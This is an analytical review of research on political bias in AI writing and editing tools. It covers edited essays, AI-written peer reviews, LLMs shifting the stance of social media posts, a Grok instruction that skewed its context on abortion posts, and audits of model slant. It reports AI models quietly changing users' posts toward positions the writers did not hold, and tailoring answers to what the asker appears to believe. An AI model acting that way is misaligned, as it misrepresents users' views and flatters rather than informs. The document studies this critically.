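One of the edited student essays fits this explanation. The student had argued for self-driving cars but conceded that "both sides make valid points". GPT-5-mini removed the concession and most of the specific objections, which made the student's existing position firmer. However, Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models tended to shift essays towards supporting self-driving cars, whatever the student thought. This would move a sceptical student's essay towards the opposing view, which is directional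 bias rather than exaggeration of the student's own view.

Researchers could test this explanation directly by asking the same people about the same policies and varying only what the model receives: the question alone, the question and the writer's side, or the writer's full paragraph. If the explanation is right, the model should produce the most neutral texts when given the question alone and the most extreme when given the question and the writer's side.

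### Reviews of scientific papers

Professional writers have more reason to check what appears under their name, so Abdulhai and colleagues looked at peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) had used the Pangram detector to estimate that AI wrote 15,899 of the reviews entirely. Emi's company sells the detector, but when he ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classified none as fully AI-generated.

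Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as fully human and one as fully AI-generated. Scores in the AI reviews averaged 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 in the human reviews. The abstract describes this as "a full point higher" and the main text as 10 percent higher, but the difference is 0.3 points, or about 7 percent.

Both reviews in each pair covered the same paper, so paper quality can't explain the gap in scores. Differences between the reviewers might explain it, since those who leave the writing to AI may also be more lenient or less interested in finding faults. Emi argues from the higher scores that reviewers are letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. If they had only used it to express their own views, he would expect the scores to match.

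Many reviewers who submitted AI-written reviews seem to have chosen the scores themselves. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers of ICLR papers gave an average score of 4.3, while a GPT model gave 6.8 and Llama and Qwen models gave 7.9. If most reviewers had copied a model's score, the AI-written reviews should have averaged well above their actual 4.43, unless the reviewers used much harsher models or prompts.

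Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised experiment at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026. They assigned willing reviewers either to a complete ban on AI or to a policy that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for judging papers. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were somewhat longer.

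This is good evidence that permitting limited help does not change scores much, but it does not rule out a gap like the one at ICLR. Pangram classed 48 percent of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the permissive policy, so the policies changed AI use by only about 13 percentage points. A gap of 0.3 on ICLR's scale equals about 0.15 on ICML's. If AI involvement raised scores by that much, the two groups' scores would differ by about 0.02 points, which is too small for the experiment to detect.

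The AI-written ICLR reviews also emphasised different qualities from the human ones. Another model identified up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review. It listed clarity as a strength in about 17 percent of human reviews and 12 percent of AI ones, and as a weakness in 14 and 6 percent respectively. AI reviews might therefore be less likely to criticise a paper for being hard to follow, perhaps because a model can process tangled prose more easily than a person can. AI reviews were also more than twice as likely to praise reproducibility, though only about 4 percent did.

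These differences in emphasis may depend on the models and methods. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared human reviews of 300 ICLR papers with AI reviews that the researchers generated themselves. Complaints about missing comparisons with other methods were more common in the AI reviews than in the human ones, and complaints about computing costs were less common. Abdulhai and colleagues found the reverse on both points. AI reviews may well have different priorities from human ones, but it is too early to say what they are.

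Published reviews are anonymous, but the score and reasons still count as the reviewer's judgment. ICLR allowed reviewers to improve their wording with AI if they disclosed it, and warned that generating a review from scratch could breach its code of ethics. Abdulhai and colleagues overstate this policy when they write that ICLR forbade the use of AI to generate reviews.

ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires reviewers who use AI to submit the assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Senior organisers can then compare that assessment with the final review to see whether the AI changed the reviewer's judgment or only its wording. The comparison depends on reviewers being honest about which text they wrote first. In an anonymous survey after ICML, Kim and colleagues found that 36.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive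 policy admitted using AI in at least one way the policy prohibited.

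## Social media posts polished and explained by AI

An AI editor can make everyone sound more extreme, as in Röttger and colleagues' study, without helping either side of a dispute. It helps one side if its edits tend to push posts in the same direction, whoever wrote them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for this push, which they call directional bias, and modelled how it might spread through a social network.

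Suppose one post scores 0.3 and another 0.7 on a scale from 0 (against a policy) to 1 (in favour). If an editor changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.8, both posts become more extreme but the average stays at 0.5, so the editor has no directional bias. If it instead changes them to 0.4 and 0.8, the average rises to 0.6, a directional bias of 0.1.

### How the researchers scored the edits

Tsirtsis and colleagues used tweets from 2016 on six topics and single-sentence arguments on eight, for a total of 13 topics because abortion appears in both sets. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba improve the tweets or turn the arguments into posts, with instructions to make posts "clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning". They worded the request itself in three ways, and in one of the versions for tweets they asked for a "more engaging" post. That arguably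 invites a change of tone, but they never asked for a change of position.

To score stance, the researchers used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each topic they averaged the embeddings of human-written texts in favour, and did the same for texts against. A new text's score depends on which average it resembles more:

score = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Here a is the text's similarity to the average text in favour, b is its similarity to the average text against, and T sets how sensitive the score is to the difference between a and b. With invented values of a = 0.62, b = 0.58 and T = 0.05, the score is 0.69. If an edit changes the similarities to 0.68 and 0.56, the score rises to 0.92.

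The final score combines five such classifiers, weighting the more accurate ones more heavily. Together they identified the side of 87 percent of the human-written tweets and 90 percent of the arguments. Accuracy ranged from 82 percent for feminism to 93 percent for cloning.

The bias of a single edit is the edited text's score minus the original's. The researchers estimated the average bias for each AI model and topic with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for related measurements. Their main estimates leave out edits that switched a text to the opposite side. These flips mostly went in the direction of the bias, so omitting them probably makes the estimates too low. The overall conclusions were the same with the flips included.

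They also left out refusals. These were rare except with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which declined to edit about 9 percent of the tweets. Refusing one side's posts more often would also introduce a slant, but the published refusal rates are not broken down by side.

The scores are limited because they measure how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side, not how strongly its writer feels. One writer tweeted sarcastically that trying to improve the world for everybody apparently "makes me ugly". The tweet, which included a feminist hashtag, scored 0.70 in favour of feminism. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B turned it into a post about being proud to stand up for equality, which scored 0.97. The original writer may have been just as committed, but the sarcasm made the tweet harder to classify. Part of the measured shift may therefore come from edits that made the same opinion plainer.

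### Which way the edits leaned

Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* that the models tended to push posts in similar directions, in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

This table gives an idea of how lopsided the edits were. It compares Google's Gemma 3 12B, which flipped a relatively large number of posts, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the nine models. Each figure is the percentage of texts on one side that the classifiers placed on the other side after editing.

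| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3 | 26.0 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Random scoring mistakes cannot easily explain a gap as large as 20.8 versus 0.6 percent. Luna flipped fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, and its flips on atheism went slightly the other way. But on gun control, Luna did little better than Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that flipped 22.5 percent of the opposing arguments.

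Some flips look like misreadings of the post. One user wrote "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B took the alarm seriously and wrote a post about thinning Arctic ice that ended with a call for climate action. Better models should make this mistake less often, which may be why Luna flipped fewer tweets. Other edits seem to come from a preference for an encouraging tone. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B turned a tweet asking whether the country was "so desperate" as to consider a woman over 60 for president into a tribute to "resilience, wisdom, and redefining what leadership looks like".

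A tendency to make tweets more cheerful could explain several of the leans without any political preference. Gemma 3 12B shifted tweets towards support for both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is hard to attribute to a liberal lean. The explanation also fits the results on atheism, because many of the tweets that count as "against atheism" are devotional, such as one about Christ becoming "a slave to the cross that men could go free". Making a sceptic's tweet more uplifting may therefore make it sound more religious. The explanation works less well for gun control, where neither side has an obviously more cheerful case.

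If tone is the cause, the bias could still be real, because someone who mocks a candidate but ends up publishing praise will seem to readers to support that candidate. But the classifiers might also confuse sentiment with stance and label a cheerful version of an opposing post as supportive. The published accuracy figures are for human-written texts, so they do not establish how well the classifiers handle AI-edited ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that involving human participants would be valuable. Participants could rate the stance of both versions of a post without knowing the purpose of the study or which version was the original.

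The researchers checked whether the scores change when the model is told to take a political side. They added one of six sentences to Gemma's instructions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", and compared the results with those from the original instructions. The more liberal the instruction, the more the edits favoured traditionally liberal positions, with support for Clinton rising and support for Trump falling. This is good evidence that the method detects political differences between edits, but it does not show that readers would see no change when the bias score is zero.

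Tsirtsis and colleagues also compared the edits with the models' stated opinions. They told each model to write a statement about a topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored it in the same way. The correlation between these statements and the bias in the edits was 0.41, so the statements account for about 17 percent (0.41 squared) of the variation in bias. Atheism was the exception, since the models' statements about it did not predict that their edits would push posts against it. A company would therefore learn rather little about how a model would change its users' posts by asking the model for its views.

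No users took part in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would notice or accept such changes. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B turned a post saying that abortion is murder into a version tagged "ProChoice". The writer of such a post would surely object, but a move from mild to firm support is easier to miss. In Röttger and colleagues' study, people usually left the AI's paragraphs unedited.

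### How a small lean could spread

A slightly altered post may affect its readers, who then write posts of their own that the AI alters again. To study this, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical description of how people influence each other's opinions. Time passes in rounds. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by mixing the one they started with and the ones they read:

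xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. Stubbornness, λᵢ, is the weight person i gives to that starting opinion. The remaining weight, 1 − λᵢ, goes to other people's posts. Wᵢⱼ is the share of this remaining weight that goes to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. Σⱼ is the sum over everyone person i might read. The function f describes how the AI alters an opinion between the writer and the reader. The ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen model has no f, so people read each other's opinions unaltered.

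For the mathematical analysis, the researchers gave f a simple form:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the writer's opinion that remains after the edit. The rest comes from ν, the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. Tsirtsis and colleagues call ν the AI's "neutral point", but it can lie anywhere on the opinion scale. An AI with a neutral point of 0.8 is neutral only in the sense that it does not change the opinion in posts that are already at 0.8.

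Suppose that Harwick's residents argue online about closing the Mill Lane pool, and that a platform's AI edits every post. Their average opinion is 0.5, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8. The average post then moves to

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53

so the bias from a single edit is 0.03. If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, the average opinion after one round is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. In the next round, residents with slightly more favourable opinions write slightly more favourable posts, and the AI edits those as well. The average goes to 0.534, then 0.543, and eventually settles at about 0.557.

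The changes shrink because each is only m(1 − λ) = 0.63 times the one before. Adding them all up gives the total shift, which equals the single-edit bias multiplied by an amplification factor:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 1.89

So the final shift is 1.89 × 0.03, or about 0.057. The factor is greater than 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which can never happen if people give their starting opinion at least half the weight. In the Harwick example, the result depends heavily on stubbornness:

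| Stubbornness λ | Amplification factor | Final shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.142 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 10 | Close to 0.30 |

In the last row, people have almost no attachment to their starting opinions, and the whole town drifts to the AI's neutral point of 0.8. A gentler AI would have the same effect, but more slowly.

The formula for the factor also assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The second assumption would hold if Harwick's residents all gave each other equal attention. It fails on a platform where one account has a million followers and most have fifty, and the outcome then depends on whether the popular accounts use the AI.

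Tsirtsis and colleagues also derive a general formula without either assumption. They interpret it as showing that which way each person shifts depends on whether the posts they would otherwise read are above or below the AI's neutral point. This is strictly true only when everyone is on the same side of that point. Otherwise, a resident whose friends are all above 0.8 might still become more favourable, because those friends read posts by other people that the AI has pushed upwards.

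### The simulated maximum of 8.9

To test less idealized conditions, the researchers ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the simple formula for f with curves estimated from Gemma 3 12B's edits. In the main runs, 60 percent of users had the AI edit everything they posted on the topic. Starting opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

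When a modest majority initially opposed abortion, the average opinion became more favourable as more people used the AI. Opinion also shifted more on topics where Gemma's edits were more biased. Across different levels of stubbornness and initial splits of opinion on abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the bias of a single edit. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results overall.

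The figure of 8.9 is a ratio, so it does not measure how far opinions moved, which is what a regulator or a user would care about. A large ratio can come from a very small bias. In the Harwick example, raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the amplification factor from 1.89 to 2.28, but the single-edit bias falls from 0.03 to 0.003 and the final shift from 0.057 to 0.007.

The factor of 8.9 is also a maximum. The shifts were largest when users were least stubborn and opinion was almost evenly divided, with the AI favouring the slightly smaller side. Under the simple formula with m = 0.9, a factor of 8.9 would require people to give their starting opinion only about 1 percent of the weight. The simulation used more complicated curves, so it may not require people to be so easily swayed, but few adults change their minds about abortion that readily. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment,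 opinions on basic income barely moved. That experiment used a chatbot instead of friends' posts, but it gives no reason to expect a ninefold amplification.

The assumption that 60 percent of users always rely on AI is high, though perhaps not absurd for some platforms. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram that AI wrote 40 percent of long posts on LinkedIn and 30 percent of short ones. Those figures cover only posts that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, so they exclude posts that AI only polished. However, people may be more willing to use AI for a post about their promotion than for one about abortion.

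The simulated users also accept every edit, even one that weakens or contradicts their point, and readers always move towards what they read. Real users might reject the edit, and real readers might dismiss a post because they dislike its author or its argument. The model also omits outside events such as elections and court rulings. The correlation between an AI's bias and the final opinion therefore results largely from how the model works. It can help estimate how much a bias could matter under given conditions, but it is not separate evidence that opinions on real platforms have moved. Tsirtsis and colleagues say showing this would take a large study of users on a real platform.

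The uncertainty in the stance scores also affects the simulation. When an edit removes the sarcasm from a tweet and its score rises from 0.70 to 0.97, the simulated followers react as if the writer had become a much firmer supporter. Real followers who understood the sarcasm might see no difference in the writer's stance. Repeating the simulation with scores from human readers would show how much of the amplification remains.

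The results are sensitive to details of the simulation. In an extended version, people became less stubborn when the posts they read differed more from their starting opinion, and less likely to use the AI as their opinions grew stronger. The average opinion in this version ended up closer to the AI's side when stubbornness was less flexible, whereas in the main simulations, less stubborn populations shifted further. The paper does not explain this difference, but the two results may be compatible because the extended version changes whose stubbornness falls and when.

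### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

AI can also add context to a post after it is published. On X, users can press "Explain this post" to have Grok give background on someone else's post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) note in *Asking Grok* that such assistants increasingly provide context and verify claims inside social media conversations. The writer's words stay the same, but readers see them next to facts the AI has chosen.

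Tsirtsis and colleagues reconstructed the feature from instructions the company had published. They took 78 of the 2016 tweets about abortion that were still online, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account. Grok 4.1 Fast explained each tweet five times, using three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neither.

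For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the claims supported the post's position, 10 percent opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and only 4 percent opposed it. The researchers summarised the difference as a support bias:

support bias = P(pro-life claim, given a pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim, given a pro-choice post)

They estimated the bias at 0.24, meaning Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to back up a pro-life post than a pro-choice one. The plausible range was wide, from 0.09 to 0.38. A similar measure of how often Grok contradicted each side gave a much smaller bias of 0.04, also toward the pro-life side.

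To find the cause, they removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. The guideline to include only relevant context increased the share of neutral claims, and the request for scientific evidence reduced it. Only one guideline significantly increased both biases, the instruction for Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

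The instruction does not mention abortion or either side of the debate, so Grok had to infer which narratives were mainstream. The results suggest that it treated pro-choice views as the ones to challenge. The bias was therefore prompted by a company's instruction, but its direction came from associations the model already had. Someone who read the instruction could take "remain objective" at face value and not foresee this effect.

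Wachter and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the words about challenging mainstream narratives, as does The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026). But the experiment removed the whole guideline, so it cannot show which words were responsible. The guideline also included "based", internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who disapproves. The term is especially popular on the online right, and it could have had as much influence as the rest of the sentence. Removing one phrase at a time would show which words caused the imbalance.

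An earlier incident also involved an instruction that took no side. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from Grok's account that attributed its extremist posts of July 2025, in particular, to an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user. According to the statement, this instruction led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread. The account gave this explanation after the event, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues compared outputs with and without the instruction they studied.

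### How far the Grok audit goes

The evidence that the guideline changed Grok's answers is stronger than the evidence for the size of the bias. The 39 pro-life posts may differ from the 39 pro-choice posts in more than their position. If more of the pro-life posts made factual claims while more of the pro-choice ones were slogans or jokes, Grok's explanations might be more supportive of the pro-life posts for that reason, which could inflate the support bias of 0.24. But such a difference would not easily explain why the bias nearly disappeared when Grok explained the same posts without that one guideline.

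Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the AI judge, GPT-5.4, five examples of each kind of claim, although one of the five anti-abortion examples appears twice. They do not report comparing its labels with human ones. If GPT-5.4 labeled too many claims pro-life, the support bias would look larger than it was. But it judged the answers with and without the guideline in the same way, so a constant error would also largely cancel out of that comparison.

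The judge's examples also determine what counts as taking a side. A statistic showing that abortion is safer than childbirth counts as a claim in favour, and a study linking abortion to anxiety counts as a claim against. Grok could therefore show a bias by choosing true facts that helped one side, so the audit tests emphasis framing. It does not test whether Grok's claims were accurate, or whether equal support for both sides would have given readers a fairer picture of the evidence.

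All the posts were about ten years old and covered one topic, while people presumably use the button mostly on new posts. The researchers also accessed Grok through xAI's developer interface, and the version on X may work differently. Neither the Oxford announcement nor The Next Web's article includes a response from xAI, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the finding.

The audit was possible only because the instructions were public. Without them, an outsider could have measured a lean in Grok's answers but could not have traced it to one sentence. The audit's results also run in the opposite direction to the edited posts, which Gemma and most of the other models pushed in favour of abortion. A platform could strengthen, cancel or reverse a model's usual lean with a short instruction, and Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law would probably not prevent this.

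### LinkedIn's switch from rewriting to proofreading

In August 2026, LinkedIn removed one of the features that prompted the study, an AI tool that rewrote users' posts, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*. Its replacement, for paying members, shows each suggested change in the text so that the writer can accept or reject it. LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, said it "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice", according to Tubefilter (2026).

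LinkedIn made the change as part of a campaign against "AI slop", or low-quality generated posts, not because of evidence about political bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues had tested only models with instructions for a similar task, not LinkedIn's tool. Still, visible changes could help with directional bias, because writers can object when they see the tool strike out "perhaps" or replace a hashtag. If they receive only a finished paragraph, they have to compare it with the original from memory.

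Seeing the changes helps users less when each one looks harmless. Replacing "guns" with "gun violence" and "rules" with "protections" could pass as two improvements in style, but together they make a post more favourable to gun control. The promise to leave the user's voice alone offers little reassurance, because the nine models in the study also had instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. LinkedIn could test its proofreader by running posts from both sides of several disputes through it and asking readers to judge each post's stance before and after.

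## Ratings of political slant and tests for neutrality

Tsirtsis and colleagues used software to measure the political lean of edited posts. Researchers can also ask readers about perceived slant, which is the political lean that readers attribute to a text. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this for answers from 24 language models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views.

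### Paired comparisons of 24 models

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that researchers wanted questions closer to ordinary use than the political quizzes in earlier tests. Their topics included school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. Readers assessed the answers without knowing which model had written each one. Each reader made about 18 assessments, which gave roughly 250 for every combination of model and topic.

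In a paired comparison, a reader sees two answers to the same question and compares them. This helps because people use rating scales differently. Two readers may disagree about whether an answer is "slightly" or "very" liberal but agree that it is more liberal than another one. Researchers can then combine many such judgments into one ranking. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and assumes that

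P(readers place A further left than B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the scores of A and B. Suppose that readers place A to the left of B 75 percent of the time, and B to the left of C equally often. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the model predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent, for A against C, even if nobody has compared those two.

A ranking like this shows how the models compare with one another, but not whether any of them is neutral. If all 24 models leaned left by the same amount, each would come out further left in half its comparisons, just as if they were all neutral. Hall explains in *AI's Political Architecture* that, to conclude that the models lean left, the researchers also asked readers directly whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, then averaged the replies.

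For 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a slant in the models of seven companies. Readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a lean four times as large as Google's, followed by the models of Elon Musk's company xAI. Averaged over all readers, ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Democrats seeing a slant in seven companies' models, unless they thought either Google's or DeepSeek's models leaned right or the figures come from different calculations.

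The ranking soon changed. Hall reports that in a later round, with models available by late summer 2025, Grok seemed the most left-leaning and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. More recently, the Washington Post ran its own test. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, writes that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments and Gemini offered arguments from both sides.

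The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. Readers then perceived less of a lean, with the biggest change among Republicans, and thought the answers were better. When asked about the death penalty, a model from Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model with the neutral instruction gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states were divided.

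Neutral answers also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Readers may have responded to those words as well as to the extra arguments. A writer can call an issue complex and still give only one side's reasons, so adding the words to the Alibaba answer without changing its arguments would show how much the words affect readers' ratings.

Hall concludes that Americans of all parties prefer unslanted answers, because Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated those answers highest for quality. But if the same person rated both slant and quality, the result is ambiguous, because someone who agrees with an answer may call it both good and unslanted.

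### What readers see when they look for slant

Hall told Harrison that readers may also see a correct answer as slanted or a wrong one as neutral. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, because they chose questions whose answers depend on values and members of both parties saw a slant.

Agreement between the parties makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A Democrat may call an accurate statement left-leaning simply because it is usually Democrats who make it, without believing that the answer is unfair. Even the death penalty involves factual questions, such as whether executions deter murder. Hall and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear.

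The task may also have made slant easier to see. Most people who ask a chatbot about school vouchers see only one answer and don't rate its politics. If one answer mentions victims' families, a reader comparing two can see that the other doesn't. In the autocomplete experiment, by contrast, most writers called one-sided suggestions reasonable and balanced. The ratings therefore measure the slant people can detect when asked to look for it, which is probably more than they would notice on their own.

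Readers who had heard that AI is "woke" and knew that a model had written the answers could see a lean to the left because they expected one. Closer scrutiny alone would not make them see a lean to the left rather than to the right. Mixing in human-written answers that take the same positions would test whether expectations have this effect.

Ratings also miss slant that readers don't notice, such as the slant in the statement "girls do just as well as boys at maths". A model that framed its answers this way could get a perfect score for neutrality.

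### Answers that depend on who is asking

Readers judge finished answers, but a model may answer the same question differently depending on who asks it. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (April 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions from political questionnaires. They changed only a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

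Their main analysis used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. For each one, they measured how far the model's answer was from the answers people in each party had given. Suppose a question has three options in order, and 60 percent of Democrats choose the first, 30 percent the second and 10 percent the third. Republicans divide the opposite way. If the model chooses the first option, its average distance from Democrats is

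0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 steps

and its distance from Republicans is 1.5 steps. Dividing by the largest possible distance, two steps, gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the model is closer to Democrats. If it chose the middle option, it would be equally far from both.

| What the model knew about the asker | Questions on which its answer was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
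| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. On average, the conservative sentence moved answers 0.081 towards Republicans on the distance scale, while the progressive one moved them 0.010 towards Democrats.

The ratio depends on the measure. In the table, the conservative sentence changes the percentages by 28 to 62 points and the progressive one by 10 to 17, which is a smaller imbalance. Another statistical model in the same paper gives a ratio of about 13. A ceiling effect also explains part of the difference, because answers that already match most Democrats' answers cannot move much closer to them.

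Törnberg and Schimmel propose that an ordinary test prompt suggests to language models that the asker is left-leaning. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked which option the person wanted to hear. Without information about the asker, the models named the option Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time, close to the 87 percent when the asker identified as progressive. If this explanation is right, some of the left lean measured by standard tests is sycophancy towards the tester.

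The evidence for this is suggestive. A model that treats one option as correct may predict that the asker wants to hear it, so its lean could cause its guess about the asker, rather than result from it. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that models' reports about their own reasoning can be wrong. A model could also read the conservative sentence as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would.

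They also note that models that initially leaned further left moved further right (a correlation of 0.80), and they argue that a model with fixed convictions would have resisted. But if all six models ended up at about the same place on the right, those that started further left would have moved further whatever the reason for the change.

A smaller test used the 30 most divisive questions and described the asker as an "ordinary American", a retiree or a student doing homework. Answers moved slightly to the right for the "ordinary American" (by 0.035) and the retiree (by 0.032), and hardly changed for the student. The conservative sentence moved answers to the same questions by 0.47. The usual prompt may therefore give a fair idea of how a model answers people who haven't revealed their politics.

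A slant score from an anonymous test is much weaker evidence of what a model tells other users than of what it tells the tester. Many users reveal their politics in conversation, and some chatbots retain what users told them weeks ago. A tester who asks each question once, anonymously, would call all six models left-leaning, although a conservative who had mentioned voting Republican might get mostly conservative answers from them. Two models with the same score could also differ in how readily they adapt to the user. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that testers vary the asker and report how much the answers change.

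These were multiple-choice answers, so they provide little evidence about framing. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a model's stated opinions are also a poor guide to how it edits other people's posts.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

Both companies have published tests that use full written answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One of the conservative questions about the border begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias.

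Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for a persuasive essay supporting each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model being tested helped both sides equally well.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side only, refusing without good reason | Unequal depth, effort or evidence for the two sides |
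| Also measured | – | How often answers acknowledge opposing views, how often the model refuses |
| Unit | One answer | A pair of answers |
| Results in 2025 | 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, with GPT-5 about 30 percent lower than earlier models | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

OpenAI's scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because even the example answers the company wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Without those answers' scores, a reader can't tell whether 0.1 is close to the best possible result.

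OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate in political conversations could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, up to 10 percent of those could be biased.

Charged liberal questions pulled OpenAI's models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. This can be consistent with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adapt more to conservatives, if the models start somewhat to the left. Adapting to a liberal would then take a model further from the middle, while adapting to a conservative might bring it closer, so the bias score could be larger with the liberal even though the model shifts more for the conservative.

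Anthropic's comparison between companies was not entirely even, because Claude ran with its public standing instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference. In a more recent system card, which describes a new model's tests, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without standing instructions, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny political stories and for persuasion. Because scores are now so close to 100 percent, the test may soon be unable to distinguish one model from the next.

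Hall objects to companies grading their own models because a model may miss a bias it shares, its grades often differ from those of American readers, and the public has little reason to trust a company's assessment of its own product. Anthropic's published materials partly address this objection, since anyone can use them to rerun the test with another grader. The company also compared graders and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent.

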